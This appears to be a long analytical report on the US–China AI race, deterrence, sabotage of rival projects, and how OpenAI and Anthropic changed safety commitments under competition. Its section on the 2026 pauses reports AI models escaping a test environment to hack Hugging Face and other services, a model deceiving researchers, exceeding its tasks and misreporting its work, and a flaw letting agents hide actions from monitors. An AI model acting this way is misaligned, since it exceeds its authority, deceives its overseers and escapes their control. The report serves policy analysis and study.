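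Now suppose each generation takes half as long as the one before: 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on. With no minimum time per generation, the leader would finish infinitely many within 24 months, just as a follower six months behind finished its second. In practice, something will eventually set a minimum, such as the time needed to train a model or build a data centre. If that minimum is three months, the leader ends up staying two generations ahead. Whether that is enough to dominate a rival depends on how much each generation adds.

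Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, which fits AI's record so far, since each equal step in performance has required multiplying the computing power. They also expect electricity to be a limit, and it may hold back the United States before China, which Graylin says builds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined.

These are good reasons to doubt an endless acceleration, but they don't rule out a large temporary one. A process that speeds up a hundredfold for a year and then hits a limit could still matter a great deal. A rival also wouldn't necessarily catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves, though Arbel and Tokson expect it would. In the example above, the follower goes through the same process and never catches up. It would close the gap only if the leader slowed down first or if it copied what the leader had learned.

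A secret government project might be harder to copy than o1 was. OpenAI wanted to sell a reasoning model, so it revealed that such models worked. A government project that used its best models only to build better ones would have nothing to sell, so rivals would see no product and have no answers to distil. But the Manhattan Project had nothing to sell either, and spies got into it. Katzke and Futerman think a project of the necessary size would be very hard to hide. The fast spread of past techniques is therefore good evidence about commercial AI but weaker evidence about a secret national project.

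### Nuclear weapons still deter

James Fearon explains his doubts about disarming a nuclear power in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). His first example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, such a country would have been helpless against a great power. If enormous advantages in wealth and conventional forces don't let the United States overthrow the North Korean government, Fearon doubts that extra wealth or better drones from AGI would let it overthrow the Chinese one.

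AGI would change this only if it allowed either a first strike that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a defence that stops all of them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. The attacker could never test the whole operation beforehand, and a small rate of failure would ruin it. If a rival has 100 weapons and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent.

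The defender can make the attacker's task harder by using decoys and disconnecting its weapons from outside networks. If a general chooses a plan by tossing a coin in private, a computer that doesn't see the coin can't predict the choice. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior if AI made them easy to find in the oceans. A state could get around even a perfect missile defence by smuggling a bomb into its enemy's territory. Russia is developing a nuclear torpedo, apparently partly because it worries about American missile defences.

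Fearon concedes that he has no answer if AGI could brainwash a country's leaders. But he objects to arguments that credit AGI with a new power whenever someone thinks of a defence, since no policy could protect against an AI that can do anything. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be probable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them.

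This reply is a fair warning against confidence, but a government that can't tell what superintelligence would do also can't count on it to defeat a nuclear power. Some of Fearon's limits, such as the need to build and install whatever the AI invents, would apply to a superintelligence too. He accepts that a state with much better AI might achieve smaller victories, such as seizing disputed territory from a nuclear power or disabling an opponent's communications long enough to win a conventional battle. Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons, could therefore have a lot to lose from a Chinese lead even if the United States did not.

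### Attacks on the leader

A rival that fears losing its deterrent may act before it knows whether Fearon is right. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such fears lead to a stand-off, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In this stand-off, each state holds back from seeking sole control of superintelligence because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project, first by secretly spoiling its training runs, then by open cyber attacks, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres.

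"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and that governments should make it more stable. Its proposals include telling rivals in advance which actions would provoke which responses, letting them see into data centres, and building data centres far from cities. In this account, a bid for first place makes a country less secure because it becomes a target for sabotage.

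Katzke and Futerman show that supporters of racing can't easily avoid this problem. The leader escapes attack only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do, don't know about the project, or think they can still win. Supporters of racing usually assume that other governments do understand, and secrecy is unlikely to work on this scale. If the rivals think they can win, the race must be close, so the leader may well lose it. Public talk of permanent superiority makes this problem worse, as Werner warned.

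States have considered attacking rivals before they grew too strong. Admiral Fisher, who championed the Dreadnought, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain should destroy the German fleet in harbour. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and in both cases the stronger side was considering a strike on the weaker, whereas MAIM mostly requires the weaker side to strike the stronger. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

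Rendall and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyber attacks may not be enough to stop a project, and a nuclear power would hesitate to bomb another for running computers. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM would become dangerously unstable if AI projects were well protected against hackers and saboteurs, because only the threat of missile attack would be left.

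Sarah Kreps takes the opposite view to Fearon in the same volume. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows what the other has, so a faster and more open race might be safer. This could work if AGI arrived visibly and didn't threaten anyone's survival. If it seemed to threaten a rival's survival, knowing that the leader was close to building it would be likely to provoke an attack.

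Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, suggests that a leader could respond to these fears by protecting its data centres, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rivals, for instance by sharing technology. Retaliation works poorly against secret sabotage, because the leader may not know whom to blame. Reassurance is more promising, but a country that shares its technology gives up some of the lead it was racing for.

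### A winner who is not in control

Katzke and Futerman also make an argument that doesn't depend on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence. Anyone who wants to race for a decisive advantage must believe that superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of a great power. An AI that powerful could also defeat the country that built it if it escaped control. And the advantage is decisive only if the AI improves very quickly, which is also when its makers have the least time to notice and correct a fault.

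This is a strong objection to anyone who calls superintelligence an unbeatable weapon but treats control as a minor detail. It is weaker against someone who expects only a modest military advantage, but that person has less reason to race. It also supports the claim in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

Supporters of racing can reply that coming second is no protection either. An uncontrolled superintelligence built in China would threaten Americans as much as one built in California, and might be more likely if Chinese developers took less care. This is a reasonable argument against letting China win, but it doesn't answer the proposal that neither country hurry, because both would be safer if nobody built such a system before knowing how to control it.

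Security also depends on who controls the AI. Katzke and Futerman warn that an AI able to dominate foreign armies would give whoever commands it the same power at home, beyond the reach of courts and elections. A government could then be secure against every foreign rival while its own citizens had lost their protection against it. This danger matters by the standards of Amodei and Aschenbrenner, who want democracies to win in order to prevent AI-powered tyranny.

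Sometimes a leader becomes safer by sharing its knowledge. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon, because Americans were safer if no rogue Soviet officer could launch a missile. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing methods of controlling AI for the same reason. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes an AI system more obedient may also make it a better weapon, whereas a lock doesn't make a missile more powerful. Governments would have to choose which methods to share, but they could start without settling who was ahead.

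## How AI companies have treated safety while competing

OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened safety practices or promises in recent years, and both have cited competitors as a reason for doing so or for being willing to do so. In 2026 they also held back, while competing as hard as ever, which suggests that fast progress need not be careless.

### Testing times

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, adds that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, and that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. According to City AM's account of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*,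 testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for later models.

All of these figures come from one newspaper report. The summaries mention pressure from Google, Meta and xAI, which is a plausible motive, but four days later OpenAI gave a different explanation in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It wrote that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still do slower "deep dives" to check those tests.

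Both explanations could be true. A small update to a model that testers already know needs less work than a new generation such as GPT-4, so comparing six months with a week is not quite fair. But automation doesn't explain why OpenAI would spend less on reducing the risks the tests found. A better comparison would use upgrades of similar size and count the dangerous faults found only after release. If those faults increased as testing times fell, the tests had become too short.

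### OpenAI's rival clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, sets two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI may release it only with adequate safeguards. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must halt development of the model until the company has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

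But if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

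Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI scores 8, and a rival releases a similar model with a score of 3. OpenAI could then drop to 4, and so could every other developer with the same clause, but none of them could match the rival's 3. So the clause stops companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but the most careless developer still determines how far the others may drop.

The reasoning behind the clause works better for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already get help from a rival's model, OpenAI protects few people by making its own model refuse. But if one company's model has escaped its control, it is no less dangerous for a second company's model to escape. The condition about overall risk might prevent OpenAI from using the clause in that case, though OpenAI would decide whether the condition was met.

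The clause is evidence that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards, but not that OpenAI has lowered them. Lowering them would require a public announcement.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In its first policy on catastrophic risks, in 2023, Anthropic made a promise that didn't depend on competitors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures.

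Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February, no longer contains this promise. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the most careless developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* cites a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

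This is the clearest evidence that competition has weakened a safety commitment, because the company itself says so. But Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because of what competitors might do, and in an assurance game, acting on such a prediction can be a serious mistake.

In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gives reasons that have less to do with competition. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, and some of the protections it had in mind were beyond any single company. Researchers at RAND, for example, judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need government help. A developer with no competitors would have had the same difficulty meeting the standard, though it would have had less to lose by stopping.

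In place of the old pledge, Anthropic makes commitments that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have a similar model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with similar models can show that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
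| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at the same cost or less | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The first three rows come from an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The appendix leaves out the case in the fourth row, where a race to the bottom would be most likely to start. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The appendix was still in version 3.4 of the policy in July 2026.

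A company can drop a promise to pause without reducing its safety work. Anthropic says it will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do, and it has added regular public reports on the risks of its models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers nonetheless think the company broke its commitments. He thinks competitive pressure is an oversimplified explanation, but not a wrong one.

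California's SB 53 may also have had some influence. The law, in force since January 2026, can penalise a developer for breaking its own published safety framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. But Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a separate document, so the law probably explains little of the change.

### Races to the top

Anthropic had hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. It says this partly worked, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. OpenAI's framework gives the claim some support, since OpenAI acknowledges in the footnotes that two of the framework's reports parallel Anthropic's and that a policy from Meta helped inform its criteria.

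Besides imitation, a government request could help explain the first wave of policies. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, which gave several companies the same reason to write one at about the same time. Since then, California, New York and the EU have begun to require such documents. OpenAI has published a separate framework that explains how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. A developer that follows these laws may be no less careful than one that wants to outdo its competitors, but its care is evidence of the effect of regulation rather than of a race to the top.

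Companies can also copy each other's weaker rules. OpenAI adopted its rival clause ten months before Anthropic made its own commitments depend on competitors. If a gap of a few months suggests that OpenAI copied Anthropic in 2023, this gap is some evidence that Anthropic later copied OpenAI, though neither sequence proves copying.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled environment during testing. They hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI says it immediately paused some research uses of its frontier models. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber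 risks* reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold after that, while smaller ones went ahead.

Anthropic's test models had also got into other organisations' systems, and in August the company said it had paused some of its riskier training environments. In September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks.

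Competition was intense throughout, so it alone can't explain why these companies loosened their promises at one time and paused training at another. The incidents explain the pauses much better, because OpenAI stopped training soon after each one and used the time to fix the kind of weakness the incident had revealed.

OpenAI's own rules may have contributed to the August pause. The company had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking, and its framework calls for a halt at that level until suitable safeguards exist. The law explains less of the pause, because the California and New York acts mainly cover publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, and don't specify when a company must stop training. Reputation surely mattered, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the incidents, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite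 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the scrutiny of AI companies to the models that had escaped.

Competition may even have encouraged OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. A business won't want an assistant that opens its applications without permission and then misreports what it did. Holding the model back was good for safety, but a company might also do so to keep its customers from switching to Anthropic.

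Martin argues in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations) that the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma and don't want to slow down without assurances from each other. He points out that both were preparing to go public, and that investors tend to punish caution. Yet OpenAI had already paused after the July incident without such assurances, which it would not have done in a strict prisoner's dilemma. Either the company feared another escape more than it feared falling behind, or a pause of a few weeks set it back too little to matter.

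The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the company remained among the leaders. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after cancelling the previous version, and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This suggests that a company can stop for a few weeks and remain competitive, but it is little help in judging the effects of a year-long pause.

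### What followed the pauses

OpenAI soon returned to a fast schedule. It named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. Eight weeks later it was selling another, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all its paying subscribers and to developers, at half the price of the model it replaced. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) notes that Terra kept the protections built for Astra. That could be sensible reuse of finished work, or a sign that the Critical level no longer slows releases.

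OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework in mid-August 2026, two weeks before it labeled Astra Critical. Help Net Security was still citing the 2025 version in late October.

The later flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's safety report, in which the new model scored close to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI released it even though poor reporting was one of its reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. This doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard, because the cancelled model may have been much worse. OpenAI also says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. Competition may have influenced the launch date, but OpenAI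 would have wanted to release a finished model even without competitors.

### What caused the Hugging Face incident

In *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, published in Pearls and Irritations, the economist Kenneth Rogoff attributes lax safety to the contest between the United States and China. His main example is the Hugging Face incident, yet he blames that incident on "human error and hubris". He may be right about both, but nothing in his description connects the error to China. He would have to show that the people who made the error were hurrying because of a Chinese competitor.

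The incident also happened during a safety test, a precaution that critics of racing want companies to take. OpenAI had turned off many of the models' usual safeguards to find out how dangerous their hacking abilities were, but it ran the test in an environment that failed to contain the models.

OpenAI's technical report divides its remedies into containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. In it, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring before the incident on the work it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every use of models with tools. None of these findings concerns a launch date or a competitor.

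In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that no model planned for an upcoming release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that the unreleased model involved was a research prototype never intended for the public. This makes a rushed launch an unlikely cause. But companies also compete in research, so a prototype can be part of a capability race even if it is never released.

OpenAI's report concentrates on technical lessons, and the company has little reason to admit that it rushed, so the report can't rule out competition as an indirect cause. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, also investigated. In a separate pilot review, they found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*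 (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified this. These findings make poor security a likely cause, but they don't explain why it was poor.

### Trade secrets

Competition can also reduce safety without making anyone hurry, because companies hide their designs from each other, and so from outside inspectors too. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but told its employees not to share details it thought likely to leak, such as its models' architecture. The article also reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood researchers in for a trial but removed some of what METR could publish.

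OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers deny this and say they had warned that new designs could make AI more capable but harder to understand. They accuse the company of putting corporate interests above safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they also fear OpenAI may retreat from a recent safety commitment, and that OpenAI denies this.

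Outsiders can't yet tell who is right about the dismissals. But the new designs that worry the researchers could start a race to the bottom. Many current models write out their reasoning, which helps people check on them. If a company found a faster design that didn't do this, its competitors might feel obliged to follow, even if all of them would rather keep models that people can monitor. OpenAI's research leaders agree that preserving people's ability to monitor models requires a commitment from the whole industry.

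### Aircraft and reactors

Other industries have combined fierce competition with rising safety. Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, looked for a race to the bottom in how aviation companies adopt AI. It found little evidence of one and some evidence of a slow race to the top. Regulators must certify an aircraft before it can carry passengers, and a crash is public and ruinous, so manufacturers have been slow to use AI where a failure could kill people.

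The history of airlines supports this. In 1978 the United States stopped controlling fares and routes, which made airlines compete much harder, but it kept its safety rules. Arnold Barnett of MIT has estimated that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight worldwide was about 1 in 350,000 in the decade before this change, and 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The added competition evidently didn't prevent this improvement, which had other causes.

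Competition did harm in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. Airbus announced a more efficient version of its best-selling aircraft in 2010, and Boeing responded in 2011 by updating the 737 instead of designing a new plane. Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Boeing had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. The regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

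Boeing and Airbus had been competing for decades while flying became safer, so competition was at most part of the cause. It was most dangerous where independent checks were weak. AI developers today are closer to Boeing's position than to what is normal in aviation, because they decide for themselves whether a model has reached a dangerous level and whether their safeguards are sufficient.

An arms race between states doesn't have to lower safety standards either. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, recall that American engineers developed formal limits on risk for nuclear power during the arms race with the Soviet Union. One of them, Chauncey Starr, proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now cite a supposed arms race with China to justify looser standards, including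 for military systems. The nuclear example is limited, though, because the two countries were racing to build weapons, not power stations.

### Telling haste from thrift and incompetence

The congressional committee could blame competition for Boeing's mistakes because it had internal messages, schedules and contracts. Anyone trying to do the same for an AI company would need similar records, because a precaution can be missing for different reasons.

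| Cause | What the records would contain |
|---|---|
| Haste because of a competitor | Staff knew about the precaution and skipped it to meet a deadline that depended on the competitor's plans |
| Haste for another reason | Staff skipped it to meet a deadline that came from a budget, an investor or a manager |
| Thrift | There was enough time, but managers refused the money, staff or computing power |
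| Incompetence | Staff believed the precaution was in place, or nobody had thought of it |

By this standard, the configuration error of September 2026 looks like incompetence. The gap in OpenAI's monitoring looks more like thrift or bad judgement, since the company chose to monitor only the work that worried it most. The early signals it missed are harder to classify, because either haste and fatigue or poor procedures could cause a team to miss them.

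During the September pause, OpenAI had AI agents look for ways out of its research environments, and they found several previously unknown flaws within 11 days. Perhaps an equally long search before July would have found some of them. If so, somebody had decided not to spend the time or money, or hadn't thought of it. But any agents OpenAI could have used earlier may have been worse at finding flaws.

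Researchers could check whether competition shortens safety testing, without reading anyone's messages, if companies released the dates of their tests. For each of the last twenty models, say, they could compare the days spent testing with the days until a competitor's next launch, allowing for how new the model was. If testing were shorter only when a competitor was about to launch, haste would be the likely cause. If it were equally short at other times, thrift or incompetence would explain it better. METR's staff may now be able to see such dates at Anthropic, but they would need permission to publish them.

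## The argument that rules or a slowdown would hand the lead to China

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often bring up China to settle the matter. Written out in full, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. China will not slow down.
2. Safety rules slow American companies down.
3. If American companies slow down, the United States loses its lead in AI.
4. If the United States loses its lead, it loses its security.
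5. So the United States should have no safety rules and no slowdown.

This argument contains all three conflations. The claim that rules slow companies down conflates fast progress with careless progress, because it assumes that being careful takes a lot of time. The step from slower companies to a country's lost lead conflates commercial rivalry with military rivalry, unless someone shows that the companies' lead is also the country's. The step from a lost lead to lost security conflates being first with being secure. "China" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a government, an army or several competing companies.

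Even if all four premises were true, they would not fully support the conclusion. A requirement to run a week of tests and a law that halves a company's computing power are both rules, but only the second could shrink the US lead by much. The premises also leave out the harm that might come from having no rules, which would have to be weighed against the harm of falling behind.

### The pacing dispute of 2026

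In a 2026 letter called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Dario Amodei among the first signatories. By the time Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people had signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted to make a slowdown possible because they thought no company or country could manage one alone. They didn't ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

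Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that the Hugging Face incident had shown how badly a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

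But Amodei thinks China limits how far democracies can slow down. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at GovAI, quotes his claim that they can slow only by as much as the lead "US companies" have over "authoritarian regimes". If they slow by more, he writes, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". This compares companies with governments. The Party-associated projects could be secret military programmes or ordinary firms such as DeepSeek, and US companies could lead one group without leading the other.

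Amodei therefore accepts much of the numbered argument but rejects its conclusion. He thinks the United States can give up part of its lead to work on safety. To extend that lead, he wants tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation by Chinese companies.

House Speaker Mike Johnson replied on 15 September that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies can regulate themselves (Reuters, cited in Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Johnson's objection did not apply to Amodei's proposal, which explicitly allowed training and technical progress to continue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was closer to Amodei, saying that AI companies should be accountable for what they create but that it was important to stay ahead of China.

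Neither reply made clear which race the United States had to win. In June, Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) had played a clip of Bessent saying that China was "trailing substantially", followed by one of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". If China is trailing substantially, Amodei's reasoning gives the United States some room to slow down. President Trump instead emphasized the stakes, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026).

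Other critics suspected a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the market race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in first place may lose less than its competitors if everyone slows down together. This possible advantage is a reason to let someone else write the limits, but it doesn't make Amodei's warning false.

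Many Chinese commentators saw the dispute as an argument about how to hold China back. In Qi's article in the state-run Global Times, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned against fear-mongering and "vicious competition". The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei asked for restraint and for tighter chip controls in the same essay. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing. Ma also predicted that no company would slow down, but OpenAI had already paused some of its training that summer.

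### Would China keep its speed?

The evidence is against the claim that China will not slow down, whether it means that the Chinese government would never hold back Chinese companies or that those companies would keep up their pace whatever the Americans did.

The Carnegie Endowment (2023) counted China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and chatbots among the world's first binding national AI regulations. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher, says in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals. Companies still have to run many tests and submit the results. Most of this work serves censorship and does little to prevent accidents. But the Chinese government has evidently been willing to delay its own companies for something it cares about.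 It may or may not come to care as much about AI that can hack or escape control.

The American government has done something similar. The same ChinaTalk episode quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who describes the system that followed Claude Mythos as "a de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime for frontier models". Officials who believed that any delay would hand China the lead would be unlikely to create such a regime.

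If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones probably would too, because they learn so much from the American companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts this among the benefits of an American slowdown, which would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. A company that depends on its rival's models can race to keep up but can't take the lead, which is why the essay *America First* calls the idea of a "capability race" somewhat misleading.

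Recent delays in China fit this account. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Another developer, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, which a US rule has restricted since 19 November. The information comes from anonymous sources, and Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation. Kyle Chan says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that measures against distillation will probably affect updates to existing models first, while limits on computing power will do more to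 hold back new flagships.

These delays come from American restrictions rather than an American slowdown, and they might not last. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

### How far behind is China?

A December 2026 article in ChinaTalk estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. The smaller number comes mainly from Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average.

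The larger number relies on work by IFP, a Washington think tank, which starts from computing power. The top American companies have about 16 times as much of it as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months, leaving 6.5 months, which is close to what Epoch observed. The match supports the estimate but doesn't prove it, because there is little direct evidence of how much distillation helps.

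Epoch also dates models by their public release. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly, so the ChinaTalk article suggests adding about two months to the lead. Besides using distillation, a company that waits can buy older training data at a fraction of the original price, hear about promising techniques at parties, or benefit from spying. The article calls all of this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind a leader.

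Chinese companies may be finding it harder to train their models on the output of American ones. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data collected this way by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. The safeguards hide a model's reasoning but not the code it writes, so a Chinese company can still test that code and train on whatever works. In September Anthropic attributed to Alibaba a campaign of 151 million exchanges, aimed largely at software engineering.

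### A test, a delay and a compute limit

A testing duty, a release delay and a limit on computing power would each reduce this lead by a different amount, and a testing duty would reduce it the least. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the main proposals would require the biggest companies to publish a safety policy and the rules their models follow, refrain from punishing whistleblowers, test whether a model can help to cause mass casualties, and tell the government if it can. The post calls these "relatively cheap asks". If a company waited two weeks for test results before every launch, each model would reach customers two weeks later, but the delays wouldn't add up, because engineers could start on the next model in the meantime.

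A release delay is longer, but it would delay Chinese companies too, because they can't distil a model that nobody can use. The ChinaTalk article argues that if American companies held their models for an extra six months, the balance might barely change. The table below shows the effect under two simple assumptions. The first is that American companies now release a model as soon as they finish it. The second is that a Chinese company can match it seven months after release by copying, or 13.5 months after completion by its own efforts, whichever comes first.

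| American release delay | China catches up, counted from completion | China catches up, counted from release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 13.5 months | 1.5 months |

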